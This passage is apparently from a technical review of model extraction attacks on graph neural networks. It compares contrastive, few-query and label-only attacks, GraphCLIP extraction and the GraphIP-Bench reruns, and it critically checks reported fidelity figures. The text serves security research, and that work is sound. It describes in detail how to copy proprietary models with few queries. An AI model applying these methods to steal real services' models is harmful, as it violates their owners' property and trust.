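The overlap seems to have raised accuracy more than fidelity. For GraphSAGE surrogates of GIN victims, with probabilities and real edges, average accuracy over the six datasets fell from 84.8 percent in the original to 80.6 percent in the rerun, while average fidelity fell from 85.4 to 83.7 percent. On ACM, however, fidelity fell from 88.9 to 79.3 percent. The rerun also used smaller networks, so the overlap may not explain the whole change.

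The new attack uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to bring some vectors closer together and push others apart. For each node, the attacker wants the surrogate's vector to resemble the victim's vector for the same node and to differ from the vectors of other nodes. A small extra network first converts both models' vectors to a common length. If v is the victim's vector for a node and s is the surrogate's, the loss for that node is

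−log( exp(c(v, s)/τ) / [ exp(c(v, s)/τ) + the same term for every unwanted pair ] )

Here c is cosine similarity, and τ was set to 1 in these experiments. Each unwanted pair consists of v or s and the surrogate's vector for another node. The full method adds a second version of the loss in which the two models swap roles.

Suppose there are only two nodes. If c(v, s) is 0.9 and both unwanted similarities are 0.1, the loss is 0.64. If the surrogate gave both nodes the same vector, c(v, s) might still be 0.9, but the unwanted similarities would be 0.9 and 1, and the loss would rise to 1.13. The surrogate therefore cannot succeed by giving every node a similar output.

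In the other addition, the attacker alters the surrogate's input by hiding each feature with probability 0.5 and dropping each edge with probability 0.1, but still trains the surrogate to give the victim's original answer. The attacker can therefore use one answer for many slightly different inputs without querying the victim again.

The attacker also changes the edge weights with a method that mainly alters the graph's high frequencies, which are patterns whose values differ sharply between linked nodes. Low-frequency patterns, whose values vary little between linked nodes, change less. In a homophilic graph, linked nodes tend to share a class, so this should leave most of the information about classes intact.

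The next table compares the fidelity of GraphSAGE surrogates trained with each method. The victims returned probabilities, and the attacker had the real edges.

| Dataset | GIN victim, original attack | GIN victim, contrastive attack | GAT victim, original attack | GAT victim, contrastive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | 79.9% | 83.4% | 85.5% | 81.3% |
| PubMed | 91.4% | 89.6% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
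| CiteSeer | 79.4% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 85.5% |
| Amazon | 80.1% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| Coauthor | 91.8% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 95.1% |

Against GIN, the contrastive attack had higher fidelity than the original on every dataset except PubMed, with a gain of more than 13 points on ACM. Against GAT, it had lower fidelity on all five datasets in the table. The GAT results contradict the abstract, where Podhajski and colleagues say the attack surpasses the original across all benchmarks, with superior fidelity.

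Accuracy held up better than fidelity. On PubMed, the contrastive surrogates were more accurate than the original ones against both victims but had lower fidelity. A loss for separating nodes may help the surrogate's classifier, which learns from true labels, without making its predictions match the victim's.

Much of the largest reported gain comes from an unusually weak rerun of the original attack. When a GIN victim on Amazon returned embeddings and the attacker had to rebuild the edges, a GraphSAGE surrogate reached 47.3 percent fidelity in the rerun and 81.1 percent with the contrastive attack. Shen and colleagues had reported 73.4 percent for the original attack with the same combination.

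The saving in queries is more useful to an attacker. On CiteSeer with a GIN victim, the contrastive attack matched the best original surrogate by querying about 630 nodes instead of 1,270 when the victim returned embeddings or probabilities. When the victim returned map positions, GIN and GraphSAGE surrogates still needed nearly the full number.

### When the queries come from other graphs

In each of these experiments, the attacker's graph and the victim's graph come from the same dataset. A real attacker may not know what the victim was trained on. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* includes an attacker without this knowledge, though its victim is very different from a GCN trained on Cora.

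The victim is GraphCLIP, a graph foundation model with 128 million parameters, trained on five graphs of papers, products and social-media users. A language model first turns the text attached to each node into a vector. GraphCLIP then computes an embedding from a node and its surroundings, and a user classifies the node by finding the most similar label sentence, such as "a paper about deep learning". The attacker sends graphs, receives embeddings, and trains a smaller surrogate to reproduce them.

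An attacker who does not know the five training graphs draws queries from three other public graphs, which cover children's books, sports products and DBLP citations. These have about 264,000 nodes, a tenth as many as the originals, and none is a social network. The study reports high fidelity in all six of its attack scenarios, including this one, but even with the original training graphs as queries, the fidelity of a GCN surrogate ranged from 68.1 percent on a network of photography products to 90.0 percent on CiteSeer.

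A separate experiment in the study shows more directly how much a mismatch can lower fidelity. The attacker used only the training graphs from one domain as queries, and the researchers tested the surrogate on graphs from several domains. The table gives the fidelity of the GCN surrogate.

| Source of the queries | Cora | CiteSeer | Instagram users | Computer products | History books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
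| All five training graphs | 81.6% | 90.0% | 81.3% | 76.9% | 82.9% |
| Academic papers only | 82.7% | 90.6% | 70.4% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| Products only | 78.0% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 74.2% | 84.2% |
| Social-media users only | 36.5% | 42.5% | 93.3% | 39.3% | 67.3% |

Queries from the social network gave excellent fidelity on another social network but very poor fidelity on graphs of papers. On Cora, fidelity was 45 points lower than with all five graphs. With queries about products, it fell by less than 5 points on Cora and CiteSeer.

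The loss therefore depends on more than a difference in subject. The social queries came from one Reddit graph with 33,000 nodes, while the product graph had 2.4 million nodes and probably covered a far wider range of text. The type of surrogate also mattered. With social queries, a graph transformer lost 22 points on Cora and a GAT lost about 17, so the GCN's 45-point loss is an extreme case.

The study also gives a mathematical condition for copying the victim on new graphs. Suppose the surrogate's embedding of every queried node is within a distance ε of the victim's, and every new node lies within ε of some queried node in both models. Then the surrogate's score for its own predicted label is less than 6ε above its score for the victim's predicted label. If ε is small enough, the two models will predict the same label unless the scores are nearly tied. The condition fails when queries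 come from a narrow domain and new nodes lie far from all the queried ones.

Attacks on ordinary node classifiers should also need queries that cover the victim's likely inputs, but the size of the losses may differ. GraphCLIP's language model represents papers, products and people as vectors of the same length in a shared space of meanings, so any graph with text is a valid query. A GCN trained on Cora instead takes vectors whose 1,433 positions each stand for a particular word. Before querying it with papers from another database, an attacker would have to find out which word each position stands for and convert the new papers to that vocabulary.

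## Experiments with few queries and label-only answers

Wu and colleagues' attacker queried about a quarter of a citation network, and Shen and colleagues' attacker queried 30 percent of a dataset. A service that charges per query or blocks bulk use may allow far fewer queries and return only hard labels. The attacker may still have plenty of real graph data, since collecting public papers and citations requires no queries. On several graphs, an attacker in this position made a fairly faithful copy with only about 100 answers.

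### Turning a budget into nodes

Researchers state small query limits in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Song and colleagues let their attacker query 5 percent of the nodes in the victim's training graph, which on Cora is 135 of 2,708 papers. *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 20 nodes per class, which would be 140 papers across Cora's seven classes. The two limits are nearly the same on Cora, but on the Physics co-authorship network, with 34,493 nodes in five classes, the 5 percent limit allows 1,724 queries and the per-class limit only 100.

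Each hard label from a Cora model carries at most 2.81 bits, so ten labels carry at most about 28 bits. A computer typically uses 32 bits to store one of the GCN's 23,040 weights. If a surrogate does well after ten queries, most of what it has learned must come from the attacker's own graph.

### An encoder that costs no queries

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski and colleagues followed their contrastive attack with one designed for very few queries. They split the surrogate into an encoder, which turns a node and its surroundings into an embedding, and a head, a small ordinary network that turns the embedding into a class. The attacker obtains the encoder without querying the victim and uses the victim's answers only to train the head.

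Against an inductive victim, the attacker gives the encoder random weights and does not train it. Against a transductive victim, the attacker trains the encoder by self-supervised learning, where the training task comes from the data itself, for example hiding some values and having the network fill them in. Both methods use all of the attacker's nodes, including those beyond the query limit.

The attacker also uses the embeddings to choose which nodes to query. With a budget of ten, the attacker uses K-means to divide the nodes into ten groups with similar embeddings, then queries the node closest to the centre of each group. Ten papers picked at random from Cora would miss about 1.5 of the seven classes on average, even if all classes were equally common. Querying one paper from each group should spread the queries more evenly across classes. On a co-authorship network of computer scientists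 (CS), this selection did cover more classes than random picks when the budget was small.

### Random weights are not random data

An encoder with random weights is more useful than a random graph because its input is a real graph. The matrix Â contains no learned weights, so a random GCN mixes the features of real neighbours in the same way as a trained one. Its random weights transform these features but tend to keep similar nodes similar.

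Suppose a random W₀ represents "neuron" as (0.6, −0.2), "gene" as (−0.3, 0.8) and "proof" as (−0.5, −0.7). Without edges or an activation function, papers 1, 2 and 3, with features (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), become (0.6, −0.2), (0.3, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.1). Papers 1 and 2 remain the closest pair, and papers 1 and 3 remain the furthest apart. With two numbers per paper, an unlucky draw of W₀ could change this order, but large changes are unlikely with the 512 numbers used in the experiments on inductive victims. A randomly generated graph has no groups of similar nodes for the encoder to preserve.

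Podhajski and colleagues quote earlier studies that trained a head on true labels with either a random or a self-supervised encoder. On Physics, accuracy was 93.7 percent with the random encoder and 95.7 percent with the self-supervised one. The gap was much larger on Cora, at 69.3 and 82.3 percent. They attribute this to the transductive setting, where the encoder can learn from the full graph, including the test nodes' links. The number of labels may also matter, because the standard Cora experiment uses only 20 per class, which leaves the head little chance to make up for an untrained encoder.

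They also altered the Physics data to test how much the attack depends on it. Accuracy fell from 90.0 to 88.5 percent when they changed half of the node features, and to 77.3 percent when they removed all the edges. They do not say whether they altered the attacker's graph, the victim's or both, so it is hard to tell which knowledge the attack depends on.

### What 10 and 100 queries achieved

The table shows fidelity to a GraphSAGE victim after 100 queries. Every attack used a GCN as the surrogate. Photo is a network of photography products, and WikiCS links Wikipedia articles about computer science. The attacker picked real nodes at random, except in the data-free attack and the column for selected nodes.

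| Dataset | Whole GCN trained on hard labels | Random encoder | Random encoder, selected nodes | Shen and colleagues' attack, with embeddings | Data-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0% | 77.0% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 19.5% |
| CS | 74.5% | 74.5% | 79.2% | 78.7% | 27.1% |
| Physics | 91.1% | 87.8% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 54.9% |
| Photo | 83.3% | 87.8% | 89.8% | 86.3% | 24.9% |
| WikiCS | 71.0% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 81.0% | 40.8% |

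The random encoder beat training the whole network by 30 points on Reddit, did slightly worse on Physics, and performed about the same on the other datasets. Selecting the nodes added between 2.0 and 5.7 points. The data-free attack did badly, but it normally uses at least 25,000 generated nodes.

Podhajski and colleagues say their method consistently outperforms earlier ones, although Shen and colleagues' attack has fidelity 7.4 points higher on WikiCS. Podhajski and colleagues also say the best earlier method needs about 5,000 queries on Physics to match the accuracy they reach with 100. Their own results suggest a much smaller saving. With 100 queries, their attack was 91.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.6 percent for Shen and colleagues' attack and 89.9 percent for a whole GCN trained on randomly picked nodes.

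Much of the fidelity on Physics comes from both models being accurate. The victim was 96.0 percent accurate and the surrogate 91.2 percent, so they must have given the same label to at least 87.2 percent of nodes.

On the citation networks, the attacker made as few as five queries. With ten queries to a GAT victim trained on Cora, a GCN surrogate trained only on the answers reached 39.0 percent fidelity. Adding a self-supervised encoder raised this to 56.3 percent, and also selecting which ten papers to query raised it to 69.6 percent. Knowledge of the unqueried papers therefore added about 31 points with the same number of queries.

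Choosing nodes by a formula can also work less well than choosing them at random. On the Physics dataset, an attacker who queried the nodes with the most uncertain predictions reached 54.1 percent fidelity, compared with 87.8 percent for random picks. The predictions of a surrogate trained on very few labels may be a poor guide to which nodes are worth querying.

### Scoring nodes one at a time

Wang and colleagues also use uncertainty, but combine it with other scores. Their attacker has the features and edges of a random 10 percent of the graph's nodes, or 25 percent for Cora-Full, a larger version of Cora with 70 classes. The attacker first queries two random nodes from each class and trains a GCN on the answers. It then repeatedly scores the remaining nodes, queries the best one and updates the GCN.

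Three scores determine the ranking:

- **Position in the graph.** PageRank gives a high score to nodes whose neighbours also have high scores. With N nodes, the score of node v is 0.15/N + 0.85 · Σ (score of w / number of links of w), summed over the nodes w that link to v. In a chain of three papers, the scores are 0.26, 0.49 and 0.26, so the attacker would favour the middle paper.
- **Uncertainty.** This is the entropy of the class probabilities from the attacker's current GCN. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have only 0.16 bits. The calculation does not need probabilities from the victim.
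- **Diversity.** The attacker sorts the queried nodes into as many clusters as there are classes, according to their embeddings. A new node scores well if it is near the centre of a cluster and if that cluster contains few queried nodes.

The attacker ranks the nodes by each score and takes a weighted average of the ranks. In the first round, the weights are 0.64 for position, 0.36 for uncertainty and 0.13 for diversity. By the tenth round, they are 0.23, 0.77 and 0.20, so the GCN's uncertainty counts for more once it has more answers to learn from.

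The next table compares this method with random selection at 20 queries per class. Computers and DBLP are the product and citation networks from the earlier experiments. The last column shows how much higher the fidelity would be if the attacker queried every node in its pool.

| Dataset | Nodes in the pool | Queries | Random nodes | CEGA | Gain in points | CEGA's gap to the full pool, in points |
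|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 1,833 | 300 | 91.4% | 93.4% | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Physics | 3,449 | 100 | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Computers | 1,375 | 200 | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Photo | 765 | 160 | 93.3% | 95.3% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Cora-Full | 4,948 | 1,400 | 74.1% | 77.9% | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| DBLP | 1,772 | 100 | 73.9% | 78.5% | 4.6 | 10.0 |

Randomly selected real nodes are a strong baseline. On Physics, querying 100 of them, or 3 percent of the pool, came within 4.2 points of querying the whole pool. Random selection was within 4.3 points of the full pool on every dataset except DBLP, so even a perfect choice of nodes could not have added much.

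Wang and colleagues give exact figures only for 20 queries per class and show the smaller budgets as curves. At two per class, CEGA can have no advantage, because every method starts with the same kind of random selection. They report that its advantage grows as the budget rises to 10 or 15 per class, particularly on Computers and Cora-Full.

Much of CEGA's gain comes from older ideas. AGE, a 2017 method for choosing which nodes to label, had slightly higher fidelity than CEGA on CS and was 0.3 to 2.2 points lower on the other datasets. In their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues found CEGA unstable on a dense graph.

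Uncertainty was the most useful of the three scores. Removing it lowered fidelity by 1.5 to 13.4 points, and on Physics, Computers and DBLP fidelity was then lower than with random selection. Removing diversity changed fidelity by at most 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues say they set the diversity score to favour underrepresented classes, but their formula gives 80 percent of the weight to closeness to an existing cluster centre and only 20 percent to how few nodes the cluster contains.

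This seems to contradict Podhajski and colleagues' finding that choosing uncertain nodes does much worse than choosing at random. One difference is that Wang and colleagues' attacker starts with examples of every class and relies more on position at first. It also averages several rankings, so a node that ranks high only for uncertainty is less likely to come first.

### When the victim receives only fragments of the graph

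Song and colleagues designed Dagger for an attacker who has only 5 percent of the nodes and the edges among them, gets hard labels, and does not know the victim model's architecture. The victim model computes its answers from this fragment alone.

On Cora, a citation remains only if both papers are among the 135, which leaves about 13 citations (0.05² × 5,278). More than four in five of the 135 papers have no remaining citations.

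Before building the attack, Song and colleagues studied how these fragments affect the victim's answers:

- **Accuracy.** Because neighbours sometimes made the answers worse, Song and colleagues infer that most of the remaining neighbours belong to other classes. This seems unlikely on Cora, because a random sample of citations should keep its homophily of about 81 percent. A likelier reason is that a single neighbour can have as much weight as the paper itself, so one unusual citation can change the answer.
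- **Class balance.** With a GAT victim, the most common predicted class appeared up to 45 times as often as the rarest on Cora, and up to 70 times as often on Computers. With an APPNP victim on Cora, one class never appeared, and another appeared only once.
- **Agreement between architectures.** Different victims gave more similar answers when they had more of the graph. For Computers nodes without edges, some pairs of architectures agreed on only 51 percent of predictions.

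The last result limits how well an attacker can copy an unknown architecture, because the same queries can produce quite different answers.

Like APPNP, Dagger's surrogate starts from each node's own features, so papers without links still get useful representations. Dagger blends the representations of two queried nodes with different labels to get more training examples from the same answers. A blend of 70 percent of a neuroscience paper and 30 percent of a genetics paper gets those proportions as its label. The attacker then retrains the final classifier with equal numbers of examples from each class that appeared.

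The table gives fidelity to a GCN victim, with the number of queries in brackets. Song and colleagues also gave CEGA hard labels and let Wu and colleagues' Attack-0 use neighbours up to two links away.

| Dataset | Dagger | Attack-0 | CEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.7% (135) | 64.3% (686) | 28.4% (133) |
| PubMed | 91.7% (985) | 93.9% (3,810) | 54.4% (984) |
| Computers | 87.4% (687) | 82.7% (8,401) | 73.2% (690) |
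| Physics | 97.2% (1,724) | 97.6% (16,072) | 93.7% (1,720) |

Across four datasets and four victim architectures, Dagger had higher fidelity than Attack-0 in 12 of 16 cases, with about 4 to 12 times fewer queries. The largest gain was 18.2 points, against a GAT victim on Computers. Small differences on Cora mean little because the test set was about 271 papers, or 10 percent of the dataset.

Blending nodes mattered most when there were few answers. Without blending, fidelity on Cora fell by 2.7 to 18.8 points, depending on the victim, while on PubMed it changed by less than one point. When Song and colleagues chose Cora papers so that the victim's predictions were more evenly spread across classes, results improved for some victims and worsened for others.

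Dagger can run without information about the victim's architecture, but Song and colleagues adjusted the blending strength for each combination of dataset and victim. They do not explain how an attacker would find the right setting for an unknown victim.

### How much each attacker already has

An attack that uses few queries may still rely on a lot of prior knowledge. The table shows what the attacker in each study has before the first query.

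| Study and setting | Real graph data | Answers from the victim | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, citation networks | Apparently the whole graph | 5 to 50 | Can train an encoder on every node |
| *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, larger graphs | A sample from the victim's dataset | 10 to 500 | Can choose from many unqueried nodes |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 or 25 percent of the nodes, with edges | 2 to 20 per class | Starts with two nodes from every class |
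| Song and colleagues | 5 percent of the nodes, with edges among them | One for each of these nodes | Has part of the victim's training data |

Podhajski and colleagues' attacker, making ten queries on Cora, has about 270 papers for every answer, compared with one for Song and colleagues' attacker. The first attack is more economical if only queries cost money, but it might not be if the attacker had to collect or buy the graph.

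The information the victim can use to compute its answers also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, CEGA reached 90.8 percent fidelity on Computers with 200 queries. Under Song and colleagues' restrictions, it reached only 73.2 percent, even with 690 queries. The victims and test sets also differed, so the restrictions may not explain the whole gap.

Song and colleagues say that the published code for most earlier attacks lets the victim use the full graph, which makes those attacks look stronger than they would be in practice. The objection is reasonable if customers must upload their own graphs, but a transductive service would use its full records anyway.

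### What hard labels conceal

None of these experiments varies only the type of answer the target model returns. The closest comparison is between Podhajski and colleagues' random encoder, trained on hard labels, and Shen and colleagues' attack, which also uses embeddings. With 100 randomly picked nodes, the two had the same fidelity on Reddit. The attack with embeddings scored 4.2 points higher on CS, 3.8 on Physics and 9.6 on WikiCS, but 1.5 lower on Photo. Selecting the nodes instead of picking them at random made up for the missing embeddings on every dataset except WikiCS. Song and colleagues report that DeFazio and Ramesh obtained higher fidelity with hard labels than with probabilities.

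The effect may be larger on nodes where the victim is unsure, because a hard label is the same whether the victim gave its predicted class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Song and colleagues measured fidelity separately on nodes where the victim's two highest probabilities were less than 0.2 apart. On Cora, Dagger matched the victim on only 33 to 42 percent of these nodes, depending on the architecture. Choosing at random between the victim's two most probable classes would match about half. Reconnaissance requires accurate copies of the victim's decisions on these nodes, so Dagger is less useful for that purpose than its overall fidelity of about 75 percent on Cora suggests.

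A service could hide more by deliberately giving some wrong labels. When Podhajski and colleagues had the victim change 10 percent of its answers, their surrogate's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4.3 points across the five larger datasets. Honest customers would receive the same wrong answers, so the defence could easily harm them more than the attacker.

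## Attacks compared under one benchmark, and evidence from live services

The experiments so far used different victims, budgets and test nodes, so a gap between two attacks may come from the set-up as much as from the attacker's knowledge. In GraphIP-Bench, Zhao and colleagues reran twelve attacks under one set of rules to try to remove these differences. The performance of several attacks fell sharply without real data, while attacks with a generator did well. But some of the benchmark's figures are hard to reconcile with one another or with those in the papers that introduced the attacks.

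### Twelve attacks under four conditions

Six of the attacks are Wu and colleagues' Attacks 0 to 5. Another three, DeFazio and Ramesh's attack, CEGA, and Realistic (Guan and colleagues, 2024), normally use real graph data. Realistic is slow because it trains an extra model to reconstruct missing edges. On Cora it took 90 minutes with the largest budget, while Attack-0 took less than one minute. The last three attacks are data-free and follow Zhuang and colleagues.

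Eight of the ten graphs are the three citation networks, the co-authorship networks CS and Physics, the product networks Computers and Photo, and OGBN-Arxiv. The other two, RomanEmpire and AmazonRatings, have low homophily. Victims and surrogates are normally GCNs with 16 hidden units, and each result averages three runs with different random seeds. The five query budgets are 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the test set size. For Cora, which usually has 1,000 test papers, that would be 50 to 1,000 queries.

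Two settings control the share of real features and real edges available to an attack, giving four conditions: both, features only, edges only, and no real data. Wu and colleagues designed a separate attack for each kind of knowledge, whereas Zhao and colleagues run every attack under every condition. For example, they also run Attack-2, which was designed for an attacker without features, with features available.

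The table gives average fidelity over the five budgets and the seven small homophilic graphs.

| Attack | Features and edges | Features only | Edges only | No real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 83.8% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 19.6% |
| Attack-1 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 19.0% |
| Attack-2 | 74.7% | 74.9% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Attack-3 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 21.6% |
| Attack-4 | 78.5% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 16.2% |
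| Attack-5 | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 20.2% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh's attack | 63.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CEGA | 83.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Realistic | 76.7% | 77.4% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Data-free, probabilities | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Data-free, labels only | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Data-free, labels and two surrogates | 89.8% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

No attack lost more than 2.2 points when only features or only edges were missing. When both were missing, five of Wu and colleagues' six attacks lost between 41 and 64 points. The data-free attacks barely changed, as expected, since they never use real data. Two of them had the highest averages of all the attacks.

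Without real data, Attack-1's surrogate for Cora had an accuracy of 14.4 percent and a macro F1 score of 3.6 percent at every budget, even with twenty times as many queries. As with Song and colleagues' random-graph baseline, these scores match those of a model that predicts one class for every paper.

### Results on Cora, Computers and RomanEmpire

The averages don't show the large differences between graphs. The next table shows fidelity at the largest budget, with the standard deviation over the three runs for Computers.

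| Attack | Cora, features and edges | Cora, no real data | Computers, features and edges | Computers, no real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0 | 92.4% | 18.0% | 80.5% (± 4.6) | 14.2% (± 10.6) |
| Attack-2 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 68.3% (± 8.0) | 68.4% (± 8.0) |
| CEGA | 93.7% | 93.5% | 54.1% (± 33.4) | 50.0% (± 30.4) |
| Realistic | 88.5% | 73.1% | 67.0% (± 44.8) | 66.5% (± 44.5) |
| Data-free, probabilities | 90.2% | 90.2% | 55.8% (± 28.2) | 55.8% (± 28.1) |
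| Data-free, labels only | 96.8% | 96.8% | 28.4% (± 20.5) | 28.4% (± 20.4) |
| Data-free, labels and two surrogates | 92.7% | 92.7% | 82.1% (± 2.8) | 82.3% (± 2.9) |

The label-only data-free attack had the highest fidelity on Cora but failed on both product networks, where its fidelity was 28.4 percent on Computers and 13.8 percent on Photo. Its macro F1 score on Computers was 4.3 percent, again close to that of a model that always predicts one class. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the statistics of these dense graphs and to the synthetic queries' coverage of the classes.

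Hard labels alone cannot be the cause. The two-surrogate version also trains on hard labels, and it reached 82.1 percent on Computers and 95.4 percent on Photo. Zhuang and colleagues' original attack also used hard labels and reached 83.6 percent on Computers.

On RomanEmpire, with a 25 percent budget and both features and edges available, the strongest attacks with real data reached 77 percent, while DeFazio and Ramesh's attack reached only 21.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues say that data-free attacks are typically within five points of the strongest attacks on RomanEmpire, AmazonRatings and OGBN-Arxiv. But they also give a range of 33 to 84 percent for data-free attacks on these graphs at the largest budget, so at least one version must have fallen far behind on at least one graph.

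### The conflict with Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues found that missing features or edges lowered fidelity by 3 to 25 points, depending on the dataset. The drop almost disappears in the rerun. The table compares their results with those of the rerun at the largest budget and with both kinds of data.

| Attack | Cora, Wu and colleagues | Cora, rerun | CiteSeer, Wu and colleagues | CiteSeer, rerun |
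|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-0: features and nearby edges | 89.6% | 92.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Attack-1: features only | 82.5% | 91.3% | 75.4% | 83.4% |
| Attack-2: edges only | 80.9% | 94.8% | 60.2% | 91.5% |

Attack-2 was the worst of the three attacks in the original experiment but the best in the rerun, with a gain of 31 points on CiteSeer.

Zhao and colleagues use the Cora figures to check their code, and call the agreement good because every rerun is within about 14 points of the original result. That margin is too wide to confirm the original finding that missing features lowered the score on Cora by only 8.7 points. They also write that Attacks 1, 2, 3 and 5 reached 89 to 95 percent under both protocols, although the original figures in their comparison are 79.0 to 82.5 percent. In the check, Attacks 1 and 2 also had access to data that the original attackers did not have.

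However, withholding the data does not restore the losses. At the largest budget on Cora, Attack-2 had a fidelity of 94.8 percent under all four conditions, including the two in which it should have had no edges. Attack-1 had 91.3 percent with both kinds of data, with features only and with edges only. If an attack builds its edges from features, its fidelity should change when the features are withheld. Most likely, the settings did not change what data these attacks used, in which case their stable results are not evidence about the value of features or edges.

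Even if the benchmark's victim classifies real nodes from its own complete records, that cannot explain why the losses vanish, because Wu and colleagues' victim did the same.

There is a related doubt about Attack-3. The original attack never queries the victim, yet in the rerun its fidelity on Cora rises from 71.2 to 92.7 percent as the query budget grows. The budget might control the size of the shadow graph, but Wu and colleagues found that enlarging the shadow graph soon stopped improving fidelity. The rerun seems more likely to train on the victim's answers, which would make it a different attack.

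Wu and colleagues' experiment is narrower than the benchmark, but it is still the better evidence on how much missing features or edges weaken an attack, because it changed the attacker's inputs in a known way. The benchmark gives stronger evidence that some attacks fail when both are missing, because that condition clearly changed the outcome.

### How closely the data-free reruns follow the original

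The three data-free reruns differ from the original Types I to III. One trains the surrogate on the victim's probabilities, another on hard labels, and the third on hard labels with two surrogates that are meant to agree. The original attack always used hard labels, so the rerun that uses probabilities gets more information per query than any original type.

Zhao and colleagues compare their rerun of the probability version with an original baseline that used random graphs, and their reruns of the other two versions with surrogates that Zhuang and colleagues trained on real graphs. The natural comparison is with Zhuang and colleagues' fully data-free attacks, which reached about 94 percent on Cora. The reruns reached 90.2, 96.8 and 92.7 percent, all within four points of that, so they agree with the original better than the published check suggests.

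The query counts match much less well. Zhuang and colleagues used at least 25,000 generated nodes, whereas in the benchmark the probability version reached 82.2 percent on Cora with the smallest budget, about 50 queries. On CS, it reached 91.6 percent with the smallest budget, which is between 150 and 300 queries. Podhajski and colleagues got only 27.1 percent on CS with 100 queries for the data-free attack, though against a GraphSAGE victim. The gap would make sense if the benchmark counted a whole generated graph as one query. Otherwise, the reruns need far fewer queries than the attack they are meant to reproduce, despite using much smaller surrogates.

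On CS, the label-only version had a fidelity of 100.0 percent with a standard deviation of zero, so in all three runs its surrogate agreed with the victim on essentially every test node. Perfect agreement from hard labels on invented graphs is surprising, even though the 93.4 percent ceiling cited in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* comes from a different experiment. Before accepting the result, one would want to rule out shared starting weights or an overlap between training and test data.

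### Spread between runs and the case of CEGA

Three runs are enough for Cora, where most results with real data vary by only a few points, but not for Computers. Realistic averages 67.0 percent on Computers with a standard deviation of 44.8, which is roughly what one would get if two surrogates matched the victim on almost every node and the third on almost none. In that case, the average would be far from the result of any single run.

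The attacks on Computers were also not all run against the same victims. A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its victim's by at most the share of nodes on which the two disagree. Realistic's surrogates were 1.1 percent accurate and disagreed with their victims on 33.0 percent of nodes, so those victims were at most 34.1 percent accurate on average. Attack-0's surrogates were 71.4 percent accurate and disagreed on 19.5 percent, so their victims were at least 51.9 percent accurate on average. Unless the test nodes differed, part of the gap between the two attacks' results comes from the difference in victims.

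Zhao and colleagues describe CEGA as the most sample-efficient attack on homophilic graphs but unstable on Computers. Badly trained victim models in some of the runs would explain the instability at least as well as the cause they suggest, the graph's average of 36.8 neighbours per node, which they think disturbs CEGA's preference for central nodes. Photo has almost as many neighbours per node, 32.1, yet CEGA reached 95.9 percent there with half the full budget. Wang and colleagues, who introduced CEGA, reported 90.8 percent on Computers with 200 queries.

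Other passages on CEGA disagree more directly:

- The main text says that strong attacks designed for real data collapse without it. CEGA is such an attack, and it lost only one point on average.
- The appendix says that the same five attacks lead under all three conditions with real data. With edges only, CEGA takes fifth place from Attack-3.
- The appendix also says that the benchmark reproduces CEGA's lead over AGE, an older method for choosing nodes, on every shared dataset. AGE is not among the twelve attacks, and in Wang and colleagues' own results it was slightly ahead of CEGA on CS.

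The claim about sample efficiency also depends on an unusual measure. Zhao and colleagues record the budget at which an attack reaches 90 percent of its own best fidelity, so a weak attack that barely improves with a larger budget scores very well. DeFazio and Ramesh's attack counts as highly efficient because its fidelity on Cora was 67.6 percent with the smallest budget and 68.2 percent with the largest.

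### Low homophily, many classes and mismatched models

Zhao and colleagues conclude that graphs with low homophily are systematically harder to steal from. The results on RomanEmpire support this, but those on AmazonRatings do not. Only 45.2 percent of the edges in AmazonRatings join nodes of the same class, yet the strongest attacks reached at least 93 percent with a budget of 25 percent. On CiteSeer, where homophily is 73.9 percent, the best attack reached 87.7 percent with the same budget.

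They attribute the exception to the labels, which are ratings from 1 to 5. Neighbours with ratings of 4 and 5 belong to different classes but are still alike, so mixing their features does little harm. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that edge homophily is too crude a measure of whether neighbours are alike.

They also take the poor RomanEmpire result of DeFazio and Ramesh's attack as a sign that the attack relies on homophily. It does fill a whole neighbourhood with words from one class, which suits homophilic graphs. But it did about as badly on two fairly homophilic graphs, OGBN-Arxiv (roughly 26 percent) and Computers (26.9 percent at the same budget), so reliance on homophily can't be the only reason for its poor results.

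On OGBN-Arxiv, the strongest attacks reached about 75 to 82 percent. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the dataset's 40 classes rather than its size, though they did not vary the two separately. The number of classes cannot fully explain the difficulty of a dataset. With a budget of 25 percent, CEGA reached 93.5 percent on CS, while the strongest real-data attacks reached 77 percent on RomanEmpire, although the two datasets have similar numbers of classes (15 and 18).

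The victim's accuracy may explain part of that gap. It was about 88 percent on CS and 43 percent on RomanEmpire, so a surrogate for RomanEmpire has to reproduce many more mistakes. AmazonRatings is again an exception, since its victim was only about 42 percent accurate.

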